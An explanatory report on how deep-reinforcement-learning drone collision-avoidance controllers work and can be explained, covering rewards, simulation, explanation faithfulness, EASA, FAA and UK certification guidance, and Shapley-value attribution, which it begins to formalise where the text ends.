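# Explaining how drones trained by deep reinforcement learning avoid collisions

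## What is a learned avoidance controller, and what does it mean to explain it?

A learned avoidance controller is software that steers a drone clear of obstacles or other aircraft, using a rule that comes from deep reinforcement learning rather than from an engineer. In training, a neural network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical score for the results. Over many thousands of attempts, it shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers call the trained rule a policy. The controller consists of the policy and the software that carries out its commands.

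Learned avoidance controllers now fly real drones through forests and courtyards that were not part of their training. Their decisions are hard to explain because even a small policy network has hundreds of thousands of numerical weights, and people can't tell from reading them why the drone turned. Research on explaining these controllers tries to provide such reasons, either by building the policy in a form that people can read or by analysing the network after training.

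Suppose a drone is flying towards a goal on the far side of a tree and turns left on the way. Someone who asks why it turned left could be asking several different questions, and telling them apart takes some background.

### One control cycle

The controller works in a loop. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example that runs on a commercial drone, the DJI Matrice 300. A stereo camera produces a depth image, in which each pixel gives the distance to the nearest surface, so a tree appears as a column of short distances against a background of longer ones. Software discards readings beyond 20 m or nearer than 0.2 m and shrinks the image to 192 by 108 pixels. One part of the network compresses those 20,736 distances into 128 numbers. Seven more numbers give the offset to the goal in three directions,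 the drone's rates of rotation, and the angle between its heading and the goal. The network uses these inputs to compute a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turn rate, which the drone's own low-level autopilot converts into rotor commands. The drone moves, the camera takes the next image, and the loop repeats, 12 times a second.

At the 3 m/s limit of the real flights, the drone covers about 25 cm per cycle. If it starts to turn eight metres from the tree, it completes about thirty cycles before it is level with the trunk. "The left turn" is therefore about thirty commands, each computed from a slightly different image, so anyone who wants an explanation has to say which moment they mean. This network also has a memory layer that carries information from one cycle to the next, so a command depends partly on earlier images.

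Loop rates differ between systems. He, Nabil and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, ran their loop at 10 cycles a second, while the policy in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sends velocity commands to a small Crazyflie drone 100 times a second. In simulation, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, found that slowing the loop from 50 cycles a second to two reduced the share of runs their policy completed from 94% to 85%.

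The division of labour between network and autopilot matters for explanation because an account of the network covers only the command. The path the drone flew also depends on the wind and on how closely the autopilot followed that command. A few designs do without this division. The network in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) issues low-level commands without a separate controller, and has flown a drone through a forest at up to 7.5 m/s.

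### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

AlMahamid and Grolinger (2022), in *Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation using Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic vocabulary as it applies to drones. The state is the situation at one moment, here the surroundings, the drone's motion and the position of the goal. (A forward-facing camera captures only part of that, and researchers call the part it captures an observation.) An action is a command. The reward is the number that the training software returns after each action. The policy maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking it now and following the policy afterwards:

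Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the state, a is the action, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If turning left before the tree has a Q-value of 8.1 and turning right has a Q-value of 7.9, a policy that chooses the action with the highest Q-value turns left.

The comparison is that simple only when the network chooses from a few fixed manoeuvres. Early learned navigation mostly worked this way, and Xu and colleagues note that the coarse set of choices limited performance. Newer controllers tend to output continuous values. In *Vision-based Distributed Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a controller that can command any forward speed up to 2 m/s and any turn rate up to half a radian per second in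 either direction. Such systems usually train an actor network, which outputs the command, alongside a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow and isn't needed in flight.

What an explanation can draw on depends on whether the controller chooses from a menu of manoeuvres or outputs a continuous command. With a menu, each rejected manoeuvre has its own score or probability, so one can see how close "right" came to being chosen. A network with continuous output doesn't score alternatives. It produces a turn rate of, say, 0.3 radians per second to the left, and "right" is a whole range of other commands that somebody would have to evaluate separately.

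### Why the reward does not settle the behaviour

The penalty for collisions does not fully explain why the drone turned to avoid the tree, because rewards are rough and made by hand. He and colleagues gave 10 points for reaching the goal, a little for each metre of progress towards it, and a penalty that begins 5 m from the nearest obstacle, with anything under 1 m counting as a crash. Dutta and colleagues add up eleven terms, several of which penalise jerky flying. Xu and colleagues had to include a term for height, because otherwise a drone could avoid every obstacle by climbing over it. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) cites a finding that 92% of surveyed specialists design their rewards by trial and error.

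Even a reward that everyone is happy with leaves a good deal open. Here is an invented case. A drone must fly 40 m with a tree halfway along the straight line. It earns 100 points for arriving, loses 1 point for every second in the air, and loses 1 more for every second within 5 m of the tree. (Set γ to 1, so that late rewards count in full.)

| | Closest distance to tree | Flight time | Time within 5 m | Total reward |
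|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.5 m | 20 s | 5 s | 100 − 20 − 5 = 75 |
| Policy B | 6 m | 25 s | 0 s | 100 − 25 = 75 |

Both routes score 75 points, so training has no basis for favouring either, though a person standing under the tree would strongly prefer one. The reward doesn't distinguish left from right either, since the mirror image of each route scores the same. Dutta and colleagues stopped rewarding closeness to a precomputed best path in their harder training courses, partly because going left or right round an obstacle can be equally good. So the question "why left rather than right?" may have no answer in terms of goals. The choice may instead come from a small asymmetry in the image, or from the random numbers with which training began.

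Exact ties are rare outside invented examples, but large differences in clearance do occur among policies that all complete the task. The clearest measurements come from a robot arm. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), policies trained with a reward term that pushes the arm sideways from a pillar cleared it by 46 to 48 mm, while policies trained without that term cleared it by 8 to 10 mm. When the pillar's radius increased from 30 mm to about 40 mm, the average clearance of one of the close-passing groups fell below zero, which means contact. The rewards differed, so the case is weaker than a true tie, but it shows how a difference that hardly matters in training can later determine whether a policy collides. Similarly, in *C-STEP* (2026), an added safety reward cut the time a simulated drone spent within 10 cm of an obstacle by over 72%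 and made its flight 18.4% slower.

### Training in simulation, flying outside it

Drones make many errors while learning by trial and error. AlMahamid and Grolinger give practical reasons for training them in a virtual environment: drones have little computing power and battery, and replacing parts after crashes is expensive. Simulation also makes it easier to provide the large amount of practice they need. Xu and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated robots in parallel and gathered more than 80,000 hours of experience, about nine years of continuous flight, in roughly 200 hours of computing.

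The real world differs from the simulator in ways that can be partly measured. Xu and colleagues took a policy trained in clean conditions and disturbed its inputs and outputs one at a time, still in simulation. Hiding some of the moving obstacles from it, as a faulty detector would, lowered its success rate by more than 5 percentage points. Sensor noise, delays and a sluggish response to commands each lowered it by roughly 1 to 3 points. All these disturbances together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the most crowded scenes.

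Results from real flights are encouraging, but the number of flights is small. The drone that Dutta and colleagues flew weighed about ten times as much as the one in their simulator, flew in crosswinds of up to 14 km/h, and at times had position errors of up to 3 m. It still completed all 24 of the main trials. The policy in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reached its goal in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights, and did worst where plants and other props crowded the arena. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report on drone computing, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that a network that stays within limits during training may break them in new situations. An explanation worked out on simulated images may likewise not hold in real flight, because it describes how the network responds to simulated trees.

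### Two tasks under one name

Researchers use "collision avoidance" for two different tasks: steering round obstacles that appear in a depth image, such as a tree, and keeping a safe distance from aircraft whose positions the drone receives by radio.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) study the second job with simulated delivery drones on fixed routes. Each drone receives the position, heading and speed of its neighbours. At each step, its policy slows it down by about 2.6 m/s, holds its speed or speeds it up by the same amount, to keep the drones at least 100 m apart. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), the drones share much the same data. When two of them come too close, the reward function imposes a severe penalty and both are removed from the simulation.

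Collision avoidance has a long history in crewed aviation, and much of its vocabulary comes from there. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe three layers of protection: airspace design and flight planning, then separation by air traffic controllers, and last an onboard system that acts in the final minute before a predicted collision. They call the aircraft under control the ownship and the other one the intruder. ACAS Xu, a version of the newest onboard system for unmanned aircraft, takes seven numbers as input, including the distance and angle to the intruder. Its horizontal logic selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). ACAS Xu thus chooses from a fixed menu of actions, but its logic is stored in precomputed tables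 rather than learned by a network through trial and error.

The two tasks need different explanations. "It slowed down because the intruder was closing fast" refers to quantities that the policy receives. A depth-image policy receives thousands of distances but no quantity called "tree", so somebody has to connect a patch of pixels with the object before the explanation means anything to a pilot. Positions received by radio can also be wrong. Zongo and Wei model satellite-navigation errors of up to 60 m along each axis, enough to make a dangerous intruder look safely distant. An explanation could then describe the network correctly but be wrong about how far away the intruder is.

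The boundary between avoiding obstacles and avoiding other aircraft is not sharp. The drones that Huang and colleagues trained avoid each other without communicating, so another aircraft is just another shape in the depth image.

### Kinds of explanation

Back to the tree. A person who asks why the drone turned left might want to know any of the following.

- Which input mattered? It could be the pixels of the trunk, the open ground to the left, or the bearing of the goal.
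- Which goal did the turn serve? Perhaps it kept clear of the tree, or perhaps it mostly avoided a sharper turn later.
- What would have changed the choice? Had the tree stood half a metre further left, the drone might have gone right.
- Would it do the same again, at the next tree or in worse light?

A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. For example, the trunk's pixels may have had the largest effect on the command, even though moving the trunk a little might have changed nothing. Saulières (2026) covers more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and finds no agreed way of sorting the methods, but some distinctions recur. A local explanation accounts for one choice of action, and a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. The first three questions need local explanations, while the last needs a global one, or at least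 many local ones combined. An answer to the third is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the output to change.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree with a branch like "if the nearest surface ahead is within 4 m and there is more room on the left, turn left". A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished network, such as one that scores each pixel by its effect on the command. Networks with built-in attention weights, which set how strongly one part of the input draws on another, fall somewhere between the two. He and colleagues chose a post-hoc method because it doesn't change the trained policy, and so doesn't change how the drone flies. But because the explanation is separate from the network, it may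 not match what the network does.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produces the network's output. Most of the careful discussion of it comes from outside robotics. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, distinguishes it from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and convincing but still miss the computation that led to the output. For example, "The drone turned left because the tree was slightly to the right" is very plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network still commands a left turn after someone erases the tree from the depth image.

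Researchers cannot check an explanation directly against the network's true reason for a command, so they rely on indirect tests, which do not all measure the same thing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, describes two broad approaches. If the explanation can itself produce a command, researchers measure how often that command matches the network's. If it only ranks the inputs, they alter the ones it ranks as important and measure how much the output changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), again about language models, proposes a more practical standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is close to what drone operators need, because they want to predict how the drone will respond to the next obstacle.

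An explanation that correctly predicts a policy's actions can still be wrong about how the network chooses them. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert from different random starting points. The test environments did not involve drones and were small enough for a program to check every state that a policy could reach. Some of the networks matched one another's actions in all of these states, yet a standard measure of input importance ranked their inputs differently. An explanation that names one input as decisive could predict two such policies equally well but be true of only one, a difference that would show when conditions changed.

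## What would an aviation authority want an explanation for?

Aviation authorities decide whether an aircraft or a piece of its equipment may fly. For software, they mostly judge documents that trace each requirement to the code that meets it and to a test of that code. A policy trained by trial and error has no specific code that can be traced to each requirement. Much of the official interest in explanations comes from the search for a substitute for that code.

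### Requirement, code, test

Suppose engineers wrote the avoidance software by hand. They might start from a requirement such as "when an obstacle is within 8 m and within 15 degrees of the drone's track, command a turn of at least 0.3 radians per second". They would break it into smaller requirements, write code for each one, and record which lines implement which requirement. Testers would then check every requirement and measure how much of the code their tests had run. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the software does something nobody asked for. If the drone turned left at a tree, an engineer could find the lines responsible and the requirement behind them.

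The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe where machine learning conflicts with it. A learned model's behaviour emerges from training, so nobody has written it down as requirements. People can't read the weights, so they can't link a weight to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run becomes pointless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can give 100% coverage. Engineers also train the model on powerful computers and then move it to a small one on the aircraft, where its outputs may differ slightly.

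Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because it doesn't give a reviewer right answers to check the drone against. In supervised learning, engineers train a model on examples with known right answers, such as photographs labelled "runway" or "no runway". A reviewer can check whether the labels are correct and how often the model's output matches them. To train a drone by reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward and build a simulator, but they have no record of the right turn rate for a given depth image. The reward is the nearest thing to a requirement, but it's a loose one, since policies that pass a tree at very different distances can earn the same score. Engineers can still write "stay at least 3 m from any obstacle" as a requirement for the whole drone and test it in flight, but they can't point to the part of the network that carries it out.

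### Levels A to D

How much evidence an authority wants depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A to E, with E for software that has no effect on safety. The definitions of these levels come from crewed aviation.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that tests must cover under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, plus evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself |
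| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | No target |

At level D, testers check the software against its top-level requirements, and nobody has to account for individual lines of code, so a neural network can meet the requirements of level D far more easily than those of level A.

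European policy follows the same pattern. In March 2024 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, a non-binding account of what it expects to ask of applicants. At first it will accept models trained by supervised learning only if they contain nothing at level A or B. Models trained by unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, may go no higher than level D. EASA set these limits because the industry has little operating experience with the guidance, and because there is no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Applicants also may not lower the assurance level of the parts inside an "AI/ML constituent", EASA's term for the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. On the drone that Dutta and colleagues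 flew, the constituent would presumably include the software that clips and shrinks the depth image.

An avoidance controller's level would depend on what the drone might hit. If the policy alone kept a heavy cargo drone away from a passenger helicopter, a failure could be catastrophic, and the limits in Issue 02 would rule out the policy no matter what explanation came with it. For a small drone that inspects crops, the worst likely result is a broken drone, but levels A to D were not meant for aircraft with nobody on board and provide little guidance for such cases.

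### Four kinds of reader

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It identifies four groups who need this: people who develop a system, approve it, work with it in operation, or analyse afterwards what it did. The guidance divides their needs into two kinds. Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators want a detailed view of the model's inner workings, which EASA calls development and post-operational explainability. End users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, need operational explainability, which is information they can use while they work.

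In the earlier example of the left turn at the tree, a developer would want to know whether the network responded to the trunk or to something that happened to appear with tree trunks in the simulator, because the second is a fault that more training could fix. EASA's reasons for requiring explanations include establishing causal relationships between input and output, exposing bias in the data, and finding regions of the input space where the model performs badly. The last is the most useful to certifiers, who need a global explanation to know under what conditions the drone would fail to turn in time.

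The investigator starts from one event, usually a bad one, and can spend months on it. EASA pairs explainability with data recording for this reason, and recording looks manageable for avoidance controllers. The network on Dutta and colleagues' drone takes in 20,743 numbers 12 times a second. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte a second, or roughly 600 MB for a 20-minute flight, which fits on a memory card. With that log, a copy of the network and the starting contents of its memory layer, an investigator could recompute the commands from the flight and try several explanation methods on them. A log of only positions and commands would show that the drone turned too late, but not what in the network caused it.

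A remote pilot has much less time. A drone flying at 3 m/s that starts to turn 8 m from a tree would reach it in under three seconds if it kept going straight. EASA hopes that operational explanations will help users anticipate what the system will do, understand its actions and trust it. Whether they have these effects on drone operators is an empirical question, covered in a later section. The pilot can probably use a short cue such as "turning left, obstacle ahead", but the full set of pixel scores that a developer wants would be a distraction.

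EASA doesn't prescribe a method for producing these explanations. Bezzecchi and colleagues give examples of what an applicant might offer, including a more interpretable architecture, heat maps for vision systems, and rules extracted from a neural network. On learning assurance more broadly, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes objectives that come without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. So a drone maker can learn from the guidance who must be able to understand the system, but has to work out with the authority what explanation would be sufficient.

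### Learning assurance, and what happens when the model stays closed

EASA asks for explanation, but it asks mostly for learning assurance, which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs that weren't in its training data, and remain robust.

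Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data, the training and the checks on the trained model, making a W. Under several of the numbered objectives, applicants have to choose performance measures and check the model against them on independent data. They also have to give "quantifiable generalization bounds", numerical limits on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on those used in development, and show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer hasn't degraded it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that tests alone won't meet all of these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input.

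These objectives presuppose a dataset that someone can inspect. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data in the simulator, and what it encounters depends on what it does. A policy that always turns left early will seldom get close to a trunk, so its training data will contain few close trunks. The objectives could still apply, because EASA's wording covers the correctness and representativeness of "data or scenarios". For a drone, the scenarios would be the simulated forests, winds and sensor faults, and the applicant would have to argue that they resemble the conditions the drone will fly in.

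EASA also allows for cases where all this falls short. AI safety risk mitigation, one of the four building blocks of its framework, is based on the admission that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" far enough to satisfy every objective. Applicants may then have to address the remaining risk by other means. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that EASA expects additional safety measures wherever full insight into the model isn't achievable. For a drone, the obvious measure is an onboard guard, a separate, checked component that overrides the policy when its command would be unsafe.

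EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have, but this provision sets out a procedure for systems that are only partly explainable. An applicant with a poor explanation can therefore still make a case if the system has a good guard, whereas an applicant with an attractive heat map and no evidence of performance has very little to support one.

### Reinforcement learning enters the guidance

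Issue 02 describes reinforcement learning in a paragraph and defers it to a later update. The two documents that followed cover other topics.

| Document | Date | Learning methods | AI levels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Supervised, with initial objectives for unsupervised | 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | 1 and 2 | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 |
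| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 | Proposed guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

EASA publishes draft rules for comment as a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, EASA intends to extend the framework of NPA 2025-07 to reinforcement learning later, along with hybrid and generative AI. The framework does not yet cover reinforcement learning because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the task on Issue 02, the paper that had postponed the subject.

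EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published this second proposal or responded to comments on the first.

EASA (2026) presented Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper under its current AI plan, and its consultation page still labels the document "proposed". For a company that wants to fly drones in Europe with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the draft guidance covers its method but the draft rules do not.

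*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, summarises the opening chapters of the 239-page draft. EASA keeps the split between explanations for end users and explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators. It accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to bound the uncertainty. An important tool is the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions that the AI must handle. If an engineer can't trace an output to a requirement, the applicant can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions, which EASA calls a "proxy" for traceability.

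For the drone at the tree, the declared domain might be daylight, wind below 14 km/h, speed up to 3 m/s, and obstacles at least 20 cm wide. If the drone hits a thin branch, an investigator can establish that the branch was outside the domain without knowing anything about the network. But if it hits a thick trunk on a calm day, the domain doesn't explain the collision, and someone has to examine the network.

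Under a new credit in the draft, an AI system's required assurance level may drop by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. EASA would exclude the most catastrophic failure conditions, set a minimum level, and leave the decision to a dedicated board. Applicants could also gather real-world evidence through "shadow operations". Both could help a maker of avoidance controllers, since a drone with a mediocre learned policy may still be safer than one with no avoidance.

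### Where a drone controller fits

EASA's AI levels describe how much authority a person hands over, and the same network can fall under different ones depending on how an operator uses it. If it only highlights obstacles on the remote pilot's screen and the pilot does the steering, it is Level 1. If it steers while a pilot watches and can override it at any moment, it is Level 2. At Level 3 the system has full authority. In Level 3A a person monitors it remotely and can step in, and in Level 3B nobody is involved. (EASA (2026), in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background with no direct link to a user or a decision.)

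The controllers described so far issue between 10 and 100 commands a second, so a person can't approve each one. Level 2 is possible only if a pilot watches the flight and takes over when it looks wrong. A delivery company that wants one employee to look after twenty drones needs Level 3. Until June 2026, EASA's guidance covered neither Level 3 systems nor systems trained by reinforcement learning.

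Higher levels also change who needs the explanation. At Level 3B, there is no pilot to read it during the flight. For Level 3, the draft of Issue 03 introduces what EASA calls delegated oversight, in which an independent system emulates a watchful human. That system does not need reasons that people can understand. This leaves developers, certifiers and investigators, so for a fully autonomous drone the detailed explanation that EASA assigns to development and investigation becomes the main one.

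European law sorts drone flights into three further categories, according to the risk of the operation:

- **Open.** Drones under 25 kg fly within the pilot's sight, below 120 m and away from crowds. Operators need no prior authorisation for a flight, but the pilot must be able to keep control, so fully autonomous flight doesn't belong here.
- **Specific.** Flights that exceed those limits, such as deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. The operator normally assesses the risk and applies to the national authority.
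- **Certified.** Carrying passengers, or flying large drones over crowds. Authorities treat this much like crewed aviation, with certified aircraft and licensed pilots.

The most natural uses of learned avoidance are in the specific category. Operators there commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, in which they rate the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the rating determines how strong their evidence must be. An operator can lower the rating by flying over empty fields or in airspace that other aircraft don't use. That is usually cheaper than explaining a neural network, so it probably weakens commercial demand for explanations in the part of the market where learned controllers are closest to use. In the certified category, levels A to D apply in something like their usual form, and the limits on levels A and B restrict learned controllers.

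### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which concerns explanation fairly directly.

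These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*) requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on unmanned aircraft under Articles 57 and 58 of the EU's civil aviation regulation. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the same requirements.

In 2026 the European Union changed the dates when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and amends both the AI Act and the aviation regulation. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and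 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

The Omnibus itself changed little for aviation. It extends the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the text, describes this as a technical correction that leaves aviation's own authorities and procedures in place. August 2028 may therefore be the wrong date for a drone maker to plan around. The Act's requirements for an avoidance controller will depend on the aviation rules that give effect to it, and the draft of those rules doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

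### Britain, the United States and the industry standard

Britain's Military Aviation Authority is more direct about training methods. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, issued on 10 October 2025, recommends that early uses rely on the most appropriate training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, and that the resulting models then stay fixed. It warns that systems that adapt in flight would bring significant certification challenges.

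Most controllers in this field don't keep learning in flight because their developers freeze the weights after training, though reinforcement learning is often taken to mean that they do. These controllers therefore satisfy the recommendation on fixed models and depart only from its example of supervised learning. The same distinction applies in Europe, where EASA deliberately rules out "adaptive or continuous learning" for now, according to a quotation in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

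For drones that don't need full certification, the Military Aviation Authority scales its scrutiny to the risk to other people's lives. It expects adaptive systems to leave a shortfall in assurance, which operators might make up with "safety net" designs, manual overrides and kill switches. More generally, it advises designers to make safety depend less on the AI, for instance by adding safety monitors developed with traditional techniques. The authority's notice contains little about explanation. It singles out reliability as the most important of the defence ministry's five ethical AI principles for air safety, and asks for clear performance targets that applicants can show they have met.

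The UK Civil Aviation Authority starts from a position closer to EASA's. In its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, the regulator finds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning, and sets out EASA's building blocks, including explainability.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual projects, one of which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network to replace a slower conventional algorithm that suggests a fuel-efficient or otherwise optimal cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose this function because little could go wrong, since the pilot makes the decision and the software is at level D. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account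 of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA agreed on a way of showing compliance and held the network to the normal standard for its level. The project is a useful precedent for machine learning, but only a distant one for drones, because a pilot decides whether to follow the network's advice.

The FAA generally puts more weight on the finished model than on how its makers developed it. In meetings with industry, it has named six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. None of these is an explanation in EASA's sense, although sensitivity comes close, since measuring how the turn rate changes when the tree moves by a few centimetres also shows what would have changed the choice.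 According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the FAA's 2024 roadmap, applicants will have to show that AI decisions trace back to requirements and that people can understand "or" oversee them. Under that wording, a system that people supervise without understanding it would be acceptable.

The roadmap also describes drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights as good places to gain early experience. Learned controllers may come into use there sooner than in crewed aircraft, under lighter rules and with fewer demands for explanation.

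A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, has been working on a process that both EASA and the FAA could accept. The standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, uses the same W-shaped process as EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the date of its first release and said it would cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on A or B. EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its own rulemaking, and the FAA worried that it focused too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model.

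### Should approval depend on an explanation?

People who would refuse to certify a black box have several good arguments. At Level 2, EASA keeps the end user accountable for the operation throughout, and a pilot who must answer for a turn can fairly expect to know why the aircraft made it. Every drone of a given model carries the same weights and so has the same faults. After an accident, an authority therefore needs to know the cause to decide whether to ground the fleet, forbid flights at dusk or do nothing. Explanations might also reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a good record, such as the robot arm's narrow clearance from its pillar.

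People who would judge controllers by their performance can reply that aviation already trusts decisions that nobody can explain at this level of detail. Examiners license human pilots based on training, tests and supervised hours, without needing to know how their brains produce each decision. If a learned controller collided half as often as the best conventional one, rejecting it because nobody could explain it would mean accepting the extra collisions. The credit for net safety benefit in EASA's draft Issue 03 is a cautious step in this direction, as is the British military option of showing that a new system performs at least as well overall as what it replaces.

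An examiner knows roughly how pilots fail, because people resemble one another, and a candidate who handles ten crosswind landings will probably handle the eleventh. Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a network outside the conditions of its tests. The Military Aviation Authority says little about explanation, but it won't accept a test record by itself. It considers testing in all foreseeable conditions infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance", and it wants applicants to plan for anomalous behaviour.

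Judging by these documents, no authority, EASA included, supports a strict rule of "no explanation, no approval". It would be a poor rule for now, because a drone maker could satisfy it with a heat map that persuades the reviewer without being faithful. EASA (2026) sensibly asks for a level of explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context", but a reviewer also needs to know that the explanation accurately describes the network. An authority that wants to rely on an explanation as evidence should ask for the results of a test that the explanation could have failed.

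## Which inputs made the drone turn?

Researchers have mostly explained learned avoidance controllers through feature attribution, which scores each of the controller's inputs. For example, after a drone turns left at a tree, an attribution method separate from the controller gives one score to the depth image and another to the bearing of the goal. Each score shows how far that input moved the turn command, and in which direction.

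How much the tree changed the command depends on what the command would have been without the tree. The attribution method therefore needs a reference input, such as a depth image of open ground. Each input's score is its share of the difference between the network's output for the actual image and its output for the reference.

### Dividing a turn between two inputs

Dividing that difference among the inputs is hard because the effect of each depends on the others. A network may respond strongly to the goal's bearing over open ground but hardly at all when a tree fills the image, so the bearing has no single effect.

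Suppose a network has two inputs, the depth image and the bearing of the goal, and one output, a turn rate in degrees per second, with positive values meaning right and negative values left. The drone has a tree ahead and its goal off to the right. Someone runs the network four times, once for each combination of actual and reference values of the two inputs.

| Depth image | Goal bearing | Turn command |
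|---|---|---|
| Reference (open ground) | Reference (straight ahead) | 4 |
| Actual (tree) | Reference | −20 |
| Reference | Actual (to the right) | 14 |
| Actual | Actual | −16 |

With both actual inputs, the command is 20 lower than the reference command. Switching the inputs to their actual values one at a time gives each input's share of that −20. Switching the image first lowers the command from 4 to −20, a change of −24. Switching it second, after the bearing, lowers the command from 14 to −16, a change of −30. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the image's score is the average, −27. The bearing adds 10 if it is switched first (4 to 14) and 4 if it is switched second (−20 to −16), so its average score is 7. The two scores add up to −20.

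These averages are Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the turn command is the winnings. For any number of inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

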